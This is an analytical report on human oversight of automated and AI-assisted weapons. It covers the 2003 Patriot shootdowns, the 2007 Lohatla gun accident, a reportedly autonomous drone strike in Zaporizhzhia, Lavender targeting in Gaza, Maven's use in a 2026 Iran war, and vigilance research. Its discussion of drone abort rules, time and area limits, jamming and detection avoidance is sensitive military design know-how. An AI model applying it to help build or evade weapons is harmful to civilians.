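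The team traced the shootdowns to Patriot's design. Engineers had automated what they could and expected operators to handle the rest, with little attention to whether people could do it. A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix this, and the information did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed, without ever testing it, that operators would compensate for the computer's mistakes.

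Vane had complained of a "lack of vigilance", and the team agreed that crews had monitored the system poorly. They attributed this to a culture of "unwarranted trust in automation", which the Army had encouraged. Training consisted largely of routine drills, so crews became good at procedures but had little practice with confusing situations. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions at both the battery and the battalion command post, and it had cut operator training after 1991.

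### Could any crew have caught the errors?

The Defense Science Board and the British inquiry also criticized training, but they put more weight on equipment than Hawley did. The Board's first complaint was that Mode 4, the encrypted IFF signal, had performed very poorly in the war and in many earlier exercises. Its members were puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. They also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match tracks the way people tended to assume, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

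A working transponder would have saved the Tornado, since the British board concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. Better IFF may not have saved White. If Hawley is right about the false track, no aircraft was at the track's position to answer a query.

The Army's board thought there was enough evidence after launch to terminate the engagement, and it recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. A Central Command spokeswoman later said that no disciplinary action was warranted. The board was right that there was still a chance to abort. But the director had not intended to launch in the first place, and had no reason to abort if they believed the screens, which still showed a ballistic missile falling towards American troops.

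Hawley holds that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Still, another crew could have done better with the same display. About 100 miles to the south, Alpha Battery's screen also showed the other F/A-18 as an enemy ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, its officers had orders to launch but waited, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, while Echo Battery was out of contact with the command post, its screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. Its officers had the authority to shoot but did not, because they no longer trusted the system. Riggs's sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft.

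Alpha Battery had more time because it was further to the rear. Echo Battery had the same equipment as the night before, but its officers now had a concrete reason to doubt the screen. Together, the cases suggest that a crew could catch this kind of error given either time or a specific warning. Both accounts come from unnamed sources, and two successes are too few to estimate how often crews would do so. Echo's restraint was dangerous, since one real missile among the fifteen could have killed many people.

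"Operator failure" is therefore a poor description of these shootdowns. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado probably had time to check, but they had been taught to fire early and had a weak link to people who knew more. In the F/A-18 case, the officer who released the missiles did not realize that the order would release them. An alert officer could have made the same mistake, and the fix would have been separate commands for preparing and firing.

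### Patriot and Aegis

With a later software upgrade, the Army tested a Fire Coordination Center inside the battalion command post. The thinking was that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves, so a larger team with a wider view of the airspace would take over the decision to fire. Hawley compares the center to the combat information center of a Navy Aegis cruiser.

This arrangement would have addressed a weakness in the Tornado case, where the battery lacked information that other units had. Hawley also contrasts Patriot units with what organizational researchers call high-reliability organizations, which keep operating safely in complex and unpredictable conditions. His examples are air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier flight decks.

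However, he does not name the control rooms of Aegis ships, and those ships have a mixed record. The large team on the Vincennes gave its captain false reports. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* that both of the jet's crew ejected safely.

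Someone had misidentified the F/A-18 that USS Gettysburg shot down as an anti-ship cruise missile, according to the Navy investigation described in Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Gettysburg's carrier strike group first realized that something was seriously wrong when its military lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on the supposed missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." In the next few minutes word spread of a possible friendly-fire incident, but nobody gave any orders. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* also reports a near miss and some systemic causes. The Navy relieved the ship's captain in January 2025.

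The Navy may still do better than the Army, but a fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked and how often its crews had to decide whether to fire. The tasks also differ, since Vincennes had the Airbus on its radar for about seven minutes, whereas a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile may have only seconds. But the incidents suggest that a bigger and more senior team is not enough to prevent such mistakes. People mostly made one another more confident in the same mistake, both aboard Vincennes and when two Patriot batteries and a command post agreed about White's aircraft.

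### What the Army changed, and what it did not

After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Commanders also prohibited crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, according to Trench Art. No Patriot fired again during the campaign, and there were no more ballistic missiles to stop. Getting permission can easily take longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so Hawley thought the Air Force had in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Air Force still held the authority to approve firing when he wrote in 2017.

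In December 2004 the U.S. Army announced satellite radios for battalion command posts and software to classify tracks better and match them across radars. The Defense Science Board wanted a bigger change that would give operators more control over what a battery does, with new displays, software and training to support it.

In 2005 and 2006, a unit trained for a test of upgraded software but finished its exercises without reaching the required level of performance. During the test, crews again engaged friendly aircraft, and the dropped and wrongly matched tracks that lead to such errors were still far too common. The Army's evaluators concluded that the software required more skill than the Army's standard training gave operators. Hawley complains that the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these problems.

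By 2017 Hawley reported some progress. The Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right and had added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions. Trainees practised situations like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's classifications. But their training was not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no figures for these errors, so it is unclear how much safer Patriot had become.

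He had also come to doubt that training could solve the problem. He thinks it is in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Even so, he does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If an enemy fired a large salvo of ballistic missiles, operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and some missiles would get through.

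## Lohatla, 2007, and Zaporizhzhia, 2026: weapons no operator could stop

Patriot's operators could hold fire or abort a missile after launch. In 2007, soldiers at Lohatla in South Africa had no chance to stop an anti-aircraft gun that swung round during an exercise and fired along its own battery for a second or two. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three people in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to Ukrainian investigators, it had no antenna, so no one could have ordered it to abort.

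### The gun at Lohatla

On the morning of 12 October 2007, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon anti-aircraft guns stood in a line at the South African army's training centre for the battery's first day with live ammunition. The crews were firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. In his statement to parliament, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, defence minister Lekota (2007) said that the gun at the right-hand end of the line stopped firing and that technicians repaired it while the others carried on, which was normal practice. When its crew resumed firing, he said, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15.

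The guns were 20 metres apart and faced the same way, so a gun that turned 90 degrees pointed straight down the line. Such a short burst could therefore hit people at every gun to the left of the one firing. Lekota said the army had spaced the guns this way for instruction.

Lekota's figures, a burst of at most 20 rounds and magazines that hold 137, contradict most of an early newspaper account. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that a "computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells until its two 250-round magazines were empty, while an officer risked her life trying to stop it. Lekota's version is probably closer to the truth, because the newspaper story appeared the day after the accident and also got the number of guns wrong. The officer may well have run to the gun, but if the burst was that short, she could hardly have reached it before the firing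 ended.

### How many rounds a reaction costs

Lekota's figures imply a rate of at least 15 to 20 rounds a second from one barrel. Suppose the gun had kept firing and a soldier had needed three seconds to notice, understand and cut the power:

15 × 3 = 45 rounds, or 20 × 3 = 60 rounds

With both barrels firing, the total would have been 90 to 120.

Other reports give different rates of fire. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) quoted Lekota as telling parliament that the 15 to 20 shots took one-eighth of a second. That rate, 120 to 160 rounds a second, would empty a full magazine in about a second, and it looks like a mistake by Lekota or the reporter. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) says the gun fired eight shells in two seconds, which would mean only 12 rounds in a three-second reaction.

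By any of these figures, the burst ended before anyone could have completed a three-second reaction. The crew's only warning would have been the barrel moving, and none of the reports gives the time the gun took to turn. UNIDIR uses the term "tight coupling" for systems with no slack between their parts, so that what happens in one directly affects the next. At Lohatla, apparently nothing between the gun turning and firing could have given the crew a pause in which to react.

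### Mechanical or software?

Within days, ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch, although an army spokesman said that people assumed the problem was mechanical. A board of inquiry under a retired general, Johan Jooste, found that it was mechanical. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported from the minister's press conference that the board had found a broken connection on gun number 124, between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun from side to side. The police investigation also ruled out software, according to Engelbrecht.

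The strongest evidence for a mechanical cause is that the board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it or explained how to correct the fault. The board recommended a redesign.

In electric mode, a computer keeps the gun's barrel within preset boundaries. Lekota said the crews had instead chosen manual mode, in which they aim the gun and clamp the barrel in place. No program was selecting targets, so the gun was not operating as an autonomous weapon. But an autonomous weapon with the same cannon could fire just as fast, and its operator would have no more time to react than the crews had.

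Semono's report does not explain how a clamped barrel swung. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, rejected the finding that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to be missing its end-stops, barriers that keep it from turning outside its permitted arc. Young said they would also have disconnected its electrical and hydraulic power. In Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, opposition politician Pieter Groenewald asked about similar safety pins and demanded that the government publish the board's full report. His party had already complained about the secrecy in January 2008, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008). The mechanical cause is well supported, but the published findings do not establish whether the army had left out a basic precaution.

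The best opportunity to prevent the accident came before the exercise. If the manufacturer had reported the earlier failure, an inspection could have found the sheared pins while the guns were unloaded. Similarly, nobody had told the Patriot units in Kuwait about the false tracks in Jordan.

### The drone at Zaporizhzhia

On the evening of 6 July 2026, the regional military administration announced that a Russian drone had hit the grounds of a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) repeated the administration's figures of two dead and nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy. The death toll later rose to three. In its first account, the administration did not say how the drone was guided.

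Seven weeks later, Kramer's New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026) reported the conclusions of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap aircraft made of plywood, foam and aluminium tubing that can carry up to five kilograms of explosive. Its operators had programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software was supposed to choose the exact target, "most likely propane tanks", but it never reached them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

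The evidence about the hardware is good. Ukrainian officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones, each with a small Nvidia computer inside, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin. Officials said the drones had cameras but no antennas, and that none of the half-dozen aircraft in the group had transmitted radio signals. But Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The claim that it was built the same way rests on the investigators' word.

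If the drone had no antenna, nobody could have steered it by radio. That alone does not prove that it chose its own target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates needs no antenna either. The computer is not conclusive evidence, since Ukrainian investigators have found the same model in several Russian weapons, including a cruise missile. The computer also held images of the terrain, but a drone flying to a fixed point could compare such images with its camera view to stay on course.

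The claim that the drone chose its own target therefore depends mainly on its software. The computer was not encrypted, and officials say they found code showing which kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognize and attack, including propane tanks. If they read the code correctly, the drone could choose a target. But a list of possible targets doesn't show which one it picked on this flight, or whether it picked any before it hit the wall. The propane tanks are a reasonable guess, but the evidence hardly supports anything stronger than Kramer's "most likely."

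Some supporting evidence predates the attack. On 1 July Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Molniya with no control antenna had struck a Ukrainian site, according to 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ*. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a similar lack of communications equipment in the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukraine says finds its own targets. But this evidence, like most of what is known about the Molniya, comes from Ukrainian analysis of captured or intercepted drones.

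Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the same institute, called the attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system had killed civilians. The reports about the Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020 were less conclusive, because the United Nations panel did not establish that any particular strike had been autonomous or had killed anyone.

### Would an operator have helped?

In the inequality for a timely correction, a weapon that cannot receive a signal has an infinite link delay. Even if someone in Russia had immediately realized that the drone was flying too low, they could not have done anything about it, and no one could have carried out the legal duty to call off an unlawful attack.

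A pilot with a video link might have seen the wall but would not necessarily have saved anyone, since the drone's users had chosen a petrol station as its destination. Local air defence officials say that Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres. A pilot who shared that aim would have flown around the building and hit the tanks, which might have killed more people. UNIDIR counts harm as an accident if nobody meant to harm the people affected, or if it happens at a time or place that nobody intended. If the officials are right about Russia's aims, the deaths at Zaporizhzhia may count as an accident only because of where they happened.

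Most arguments for human supervision assume that the supervisor wants to spare civilians. The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries would have stopped at once if they had known what they were shooting at. It is doubtful that the people who launched the Molniya would have done the same, and the missing antenna may have mattered less than the choice of target.

Leaving the antenna out also benefits Russia, because the enemy has no radio link to jam and cannot trace a pilot's signals. Kramer notes that drone pilots have become prime targets. Beskrestnov cautioned that drone detectors no longer protected people on the ground from these Molniyas, because many detectors work by picking up radio signals.

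### The Switchblade and the interceptor crew

A weapon that does have a link can lose it. In January 2026 Beskrestnov described how a Ukrainian Switchblade 600, an American-made loitering munition, lost its link and a Ukrainian crew then shot it down. Novyny Donbasu published his account, which is the only source for the details.

The Switchblade's crew had launched it at an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut off their control. The drone flew back to a reserve point and circled near Ukrainian positions, where a monitoring system wrongly marked it as hostile. The crew of an interceptor drone mistook it for a Russian V2U and destroyed it.

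The incident began with a malfunction, the loss of the drone's communications. Returning to a safe place was a sensible response, but it made the drone look dangerous to everyone who did not know its history, because an unidentified drone circling over friendly troops could easily be a Russian one looking for a target. The interceptor crew's own equipment may have been working perfectly, but the drone had been wrongly labeled hostile. The crew therefore expected an enemy drone, and its appearance did not contradict the label, since many drones look alike. Beskrestnov said that interceptor pilots have only seconds to identify a target while their commanders demand quick results.

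The Switchblade's crew would have known that they had lost contact with a drone, and presumably where its reserve point was. They could probably have corrected the mistake if they had had a way to get this information to the monitoring system or the interceptor crew in time. Marking reserve points on the air defenders' map before launch would have been an easy precaution, although the map would have to be kept secret from Russian forces.

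Beskrestnov's remedy is a reliable way to tell friendly drones from hostile ones. That would help, but if drones identified themselves by automatic radio reply, the same jamming that cut the control link might also block the reply. The drone would then look more like an enemy, as the British Tornado did when its transponder was silent.

### What can stand in for an operator

People who cannot control a weapon after launch can still limit what it does by setting rules beforehand, and American policy already calls for some of these limits. A time limit disarms the weapon after a set period. An area limit keeps it from moving or firing outside a permitted zone. A self-destruct rule makes it blow up if it has not found a target or has lost contact. An abort rule makes it break off under particular conditions, such as an obstacle ahead or a person near the target.

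The table applies these measures to the three incidents.

| Measure | Lohatla gun | Zaporizhzhia drone | Switchblade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | No, the burst was too short | Probably not, since it crashed on its way in | Only if it ran out before the interceptor arrived |
| Area limit | Yes, if end-stops had blocked the turn | Only if it had kept the drone away from the buildings near the station | No, unless the air defenders also knew the permitted zone |
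| Self-destruction | No | Not safely over a city street | It would have prevented the mix-up but still destroyed the drone |
| Abort rule | Yes, if leaving the permitted arc had cut the power quickly enough | Only if the drone had detected the wall or the people in time | It already had one, which sent it to the reserve point |

End-stops would probably have been the best of these measures at Lohatla, assuming Young was right about what they did. They work without detecting a fault or relying on anyone nearby to understand it and act. A software boundary might have been less effective, because if the connection to the gearbox had broken, a computer's command to stop turning would not have stopped the gun.

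For a drone, a time limit also restricts the area in which it can do harm, but less than one might expect. Take an invented speed of 100 kilometres an hour. In one minute of searching, the drone can travel

100 km/h × 1/60 h ≈ 1.7 km

A circle of that radius covers almost nine square kilometres, which in a city could include thousands of homes. Cutting the search to ten seconds reduces the radius to about 280 metres and the area to a quarter of a square kilometre. The drone might then fail to find its target, which gives its users a reason to allow a longer search.

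An area limit avoids this problem, provided the drone can determine its position. But at Zaporizhzhia, the people who chose the petrol station would also have set the limit, so they would have included the station in the permitted zone. A boundary that excluded everywhere close enough to a home for the blast to reach it would have spared the people by the wall, but it would also have ruled out many attacks in a city.

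Self-destruction stops a lost drone from flying on and keeps the enemy from examining it, but five kilograms of explosive can kill people whether the drone hits a wall or blows itself up above them. It would usually be better for the drone to disarm its warhead and fall, which could still hurt someone but would do far less damage. Designers could also keep the warhead unarmed until the software had recognized a target at close range. This might have prevented the explosion at the wall if the drone had not yet found the tanks. The drawback for the attacker is that an unexploded drone leaves the kind of evidence that Ukrainian investigators found in Zaporizhzhia.

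Abort rules come closest to replacing an operator's judgment. Kramer reports that some experts argue weapons should be required to carry AI, because a weapon that can check its target before striking is safer than an unguided shell or bomb. This is plausible if the software has been trained on when to abort as well as what to attack. A program trained to find propane tanks may have no category for a child standing beside one. Even a program that can recognize people will miss some of them. Abort rules also depend on the same camera used to find the target, so a rule about walls won't help if the camera fails to detect the wall.

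Designers also have to decide what the drone does when it finds no target. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware. The sheeting protects everyone nearby if a deceived drone disarms itself, but if the drone picks the next most likely object instead, the sheeting may only shift the explosion to that object.

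Operators can also keep some control over a drone by giving it a receiver that listens for an abort command but transmits nothing, which leaves little or nothing for a detector to use to find the drone. They would not see through its camera, but they could stop it if they learned from elsewhere that civilians had arrived. However, jamming could block the command, and an enemy who worked out the code could send it to every drone in the air. If the drone is set to abort whenever it loses the signal, jamming can no longer prevent an abort, but the enemy can stop the attack by jamming. Jamming from the operators' own side can also stop an attack, as it did for the Switchblade's crew.

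## Lavender in Gaza: checking targets proposed by a machine

Kahn and colleagues class Lavender, a program that the Israeli military has reportedly used to pick out suspected militants in Gaza, as a decision-support system, meaning software that recommends a target and leaves the decision to a person. It is not an autonomous weapon, but it matters here because a human check was the safeguard against bombing someone the program had misidentified. An Israeli officer could stop an attack by not approving it, whereas nobody could have called back the drone at Zaporizhzhia.

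### From a score to a list

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation with the Israeli news site Local Call, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender gave almost all of Gaza's roughly 2.3 million people a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. Engineers had trained it on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and it gave high scores to people who resembled them. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a similar system and lists characteristics that could raise a score, such as changing phones every few months or being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

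Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. The list peaked at 37,000 names, according to a senior officer whom the magazine calls B., but the number depended on where the army set the threshold. He said officers lowered it on days when targets ran out. At times the army also defined a Hamas operative more broadly, and the program then returned police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the training data had also included civil defence workers, which would have taught the program to treat their communication patterns as suspicious.

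About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender had classified 90 per cent of them correctly. After that, the sources said, the army let officers act on Lavender's output without examining the underlying intelligence.

For alleged junior militants, the only remaining identity check was whether the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their ranks, so a woman's name suggested an error. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and could tell from a voice whether the target was a man. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The later assessment of expected civilian casualties did not re-examine the target's identity.

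If this account is right, the officers knew about the errors and had accepted them, whereas the Patriot crews had monitored their system poorly. One source said that "mistakes were treated statistically", and another thought it was not worth the time to verify a junior militant. An officer who followed the procedure perfectly would still have approved every man Lavender had listed by mistake.

B. defended the system by saying he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The risk that such a soldier would seek revenge is a good reason not to let him choose targets alone, but it is a weaker reason to drop a check that could only take names off the list.

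### Seconds, minutes or hours

The Israeli military denied the report the same day. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", according to The Washington Times (2024). It told +972 that its tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target.

The first part of this denial is hard to accept as it stands, because the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described in a 2023 lecture a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants, with a threshold for attack. The claim about independent verification is more plausible as a description of the rules than of what officers always did.

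Dwoskin (2024) investigated the same systems for The Washington Post in *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald republished. Three people confirm in the article that Lavender scored individuals. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the unit that produced targets, and many vetted recommendations from Lavender and from Gospel, a system that proposed buildings and other sites. Vetting took from three minutes to five hours. The army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but it cut this to one at the start of the war.

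In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues cite Dwoskin's article to support their claim that the early reports of operators having only seconds to check a target were "likely incorrect". They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept. They are probably right about the commanders, since people set the threshold and decided that 90 per cent was good enough. But the article only partly supports their claim about seconds. It also quotes a soldier who saw attacks on people with no corroboration of Lavender's prediction, and another source who said that at certain times the only check was whether the target was male, which is the check B. said he did in 20 seconds.

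The two accounts may describe different work. Three minutes could be the minimum for vetting that included some intelligence, and 20 seconds the time for a voice check on a suspected junior militant when the army had dropped the other checks. The figures don't show how many names received each kind of check. The magazine's sources also disagree about dates. Some said approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, while another said the mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge such claims without access to the systems.

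### What a 10 per cent error rate would mean

Suppose the list held 37,000 names and 10 per cent of them were wrong:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700

The table shows how many of those would remain after a review, assuming that the reviewers removed no correct names.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong names removed | Wrong names left | Share of the remaining list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 740 | 2,960 | 8.2% |
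| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |
| 80% | 2,960 | 740 | 2.2% |

Even reviewers who caught four errors in five would leave 740 people on the list by mistake. Checking only a target's sex would catch only the women listed by mistake. If women made up a fifth of the wrong names, this check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960 men wrongly listed. Experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine, but their participants could at least look at the evidence.

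These figures are not estimates of deaths, because the army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, and an attack on a house could kill many people whom Lavender had not listed. According to the sources, the army at times accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The 10 per cent is also uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 wrong names. More importantly, the result applied only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Suppose 10,000 names clear a high threshold and 1,000 are wrong. If lowering the threshold adds 5,000 people who look less like known militants, and 1,500 of them are wrong, the error rate rises from 10 per cent to almost 17. Nobody would know about the increase without drawing a new sample.

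It is also unclear what the staff counted as correct. According to the magazine, they tested for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government and employed civilians. If the staff counted civil servants as correct, the share of people who were not fighters would have been higher than 10 per cent.

The army had time to spend several minutes on each name instead of only checking the voice, but a thorough check of every name was incompatible with the pace of bombing it wanted in the first weeks. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each. At three minutes each, it takes 1,850 hours, which 300 people could finish in one eight-hour day. At five hours each, it takes 185,000 hours, or 77 such days, and the same people also had to vet Gospel's targets.

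### Checking a record against itself

More time helps only if the reviewer spends it on different evidence. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. Lavender linked the phone to the militant, so the new user came under suspicion. An officer who listened to the phone would hear a man's voice and approve the target. Half an hour with the phone's records, the same data behind Lavender's mistake, would not necessarily have helped, because they would show real contacts with militants from before the phone changed hands.

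Facial recognition had a similar weakness. According to the NZ Herald, soldiers compared photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members. Even a correct match could not show whether a person belonged in the database.

Evidence from a human source could correct this kind of error, because an informant who knows the family might say who uses the phone now. That makes the cut from two human sources to one important. Suppose each source would wrongly confirm 20 per cent of the mistaken names, and that the sources err independently:

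One source: 3,700 × 0.2 = 740

Two sources: 3,700 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 148

Dropping one source would leave five times as many mistakes. The real difference would be smaller if both informants had heard the same rumour.

Senior commanders were poorly placed to make up for weak checks by their subordinates. Dwoskin's sources said the reports commanders received did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a person. Although an analyst could open the information behind a prediction, commanders had no way to tell which targets needed a second look.

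### Maven in the Iran war

The United States relied on another decision-support system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war with Iran. Maven combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to help commanders choose targets and ways to strike them. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reports that Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and, according to people familiar with the operations, also runs Anthropic's language model Claude.

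American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and more than 2,000 in about the first week. The total reached 13,000 after a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). These figures don't show how many targets Maven proposed or how many were mistakes. *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined in April to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

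Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told Manson that AI helps with initial screening of incoming data, which frees analysts for verification. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command, said that humans make the final decisions about what to attack and when. Neither officer specified in these statements how long an analyst spends on a target or what evidence the analyst sees.

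Maven's main attraction is that it saves labour, but having fewer people can also leave less time to review each target. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an American corps used it with 20 people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Newsmax cites a think tank's estimate that the campaign against Iran had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Twenty people reviewing 500 targets in an eight-hour day would have about 19 minutes for each if they did nothing else, while 2,000 people could spend 32 hours of work on each. This is only an illustration, since Central Command surely had more than 20 people, but a military that wants careful review has to use some of the labour it saves for checking.

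### The school at Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed a series of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, rushed planning, cuts in the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI.

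The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* reports that American analysts noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Targeting officials reportedly used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. This is odd, because commercial images show a wall between the school and the base by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. Perhaps the military's image was older than reported, or too poor to show what the building was.

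Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". If this account is right, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that the target was sound.

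The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public evidence does not show that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school. An ordinary database could have passed on the same wrong entry. According to the officials, Maven added misplaced trust and speed. Preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and much of that work now took minutes. Someone might have used those hours to question the entry, though people had reviewed the building in the years before the war without correcting the database.

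This evidence comes from unnamed officials describing a report that the Pentagon had not released by October 2026. A United Nations fact-finding mission separately found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

The error at Minab should have been much easier to catch than a phone changing hands in Gaza. The Slovenian article *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo* reports that the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, so a few minutes with a public map might have been enough to notice it. The Pentagon had teams whose job included looking for civilians near a target, but none of them reviewed the site before the attack.

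Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. One person familiar with the matter said it had already found some anomalies. The function could have helped at Minab if it had compared the database with recent images or a public map. But if it had searched only the records already in Maven, it would probably have missed the analysts' remarks from 2019, as the planners did.

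## Laboratory evidence on watching automation for rare failures

Operators of an autonomous weapon can make an error of omission if the weapon fails without an alarm, like the American staff who reportedly counted on Maven to flag bad intelligence before the Minab strike. Psychologists have studied such errors since the Second World War, mostly by asking volunteers to watch a display for a rare signal.

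### Long watches

During the Second World War, British radar observers on long patrol flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more blips from German submarines the longer they watched, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review for the US National Research Council, describes his 1948 "clock test", in which people watched a pointer step round a dial for two hours and reported every double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

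Psychologists call this loss the vigilance decrement, and many later experiments have reproduced it. The decline usually ends within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15. Replacing the operator every hour would therefore be too late to prevent most of it.

The reason for the decline is less settled. People might become worse at telling a signal from the background, or they might see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting anything. Researchers use signal detection theory to distinguish these explanations, counting false alarms as well as correct detections. In many experiments, both fell while participants' ability to tell signals from the background stayed the same. The participants had become more cautious, perhaps because they had learned how rare the signals were. Their perception got worse mainly in very demanding tasks, with faint signals,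 rapid events or a lot to remember.

A weapon's operator who fails to see a symbol jump across the screen may need a better display, but one who sees the jump and decides that it is probably nothing may ignore the better display too.

The same review reports that people detect signals faster and more often when the signals are more frequent. They also do better with sounds than with images, and better still when they can both hear and see a signal. An operator has none of these advantages when a weapon rarely fails and shows its failures only as small changes on a screen.

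### Relying on a steady machine

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine to help them, whereas the operator of an automated weapon has to catch the errors of a machine that does most of the work. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this arrangement with 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. The participants kept a target centred with a joystick, moved fuel between tanks, and supervised a program that monitored four gauges.

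When a gauge went wrong, the program normally switched on a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the gauge and press a key before the fault cleared itself after ten seconds. Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half the participants, the program caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9.

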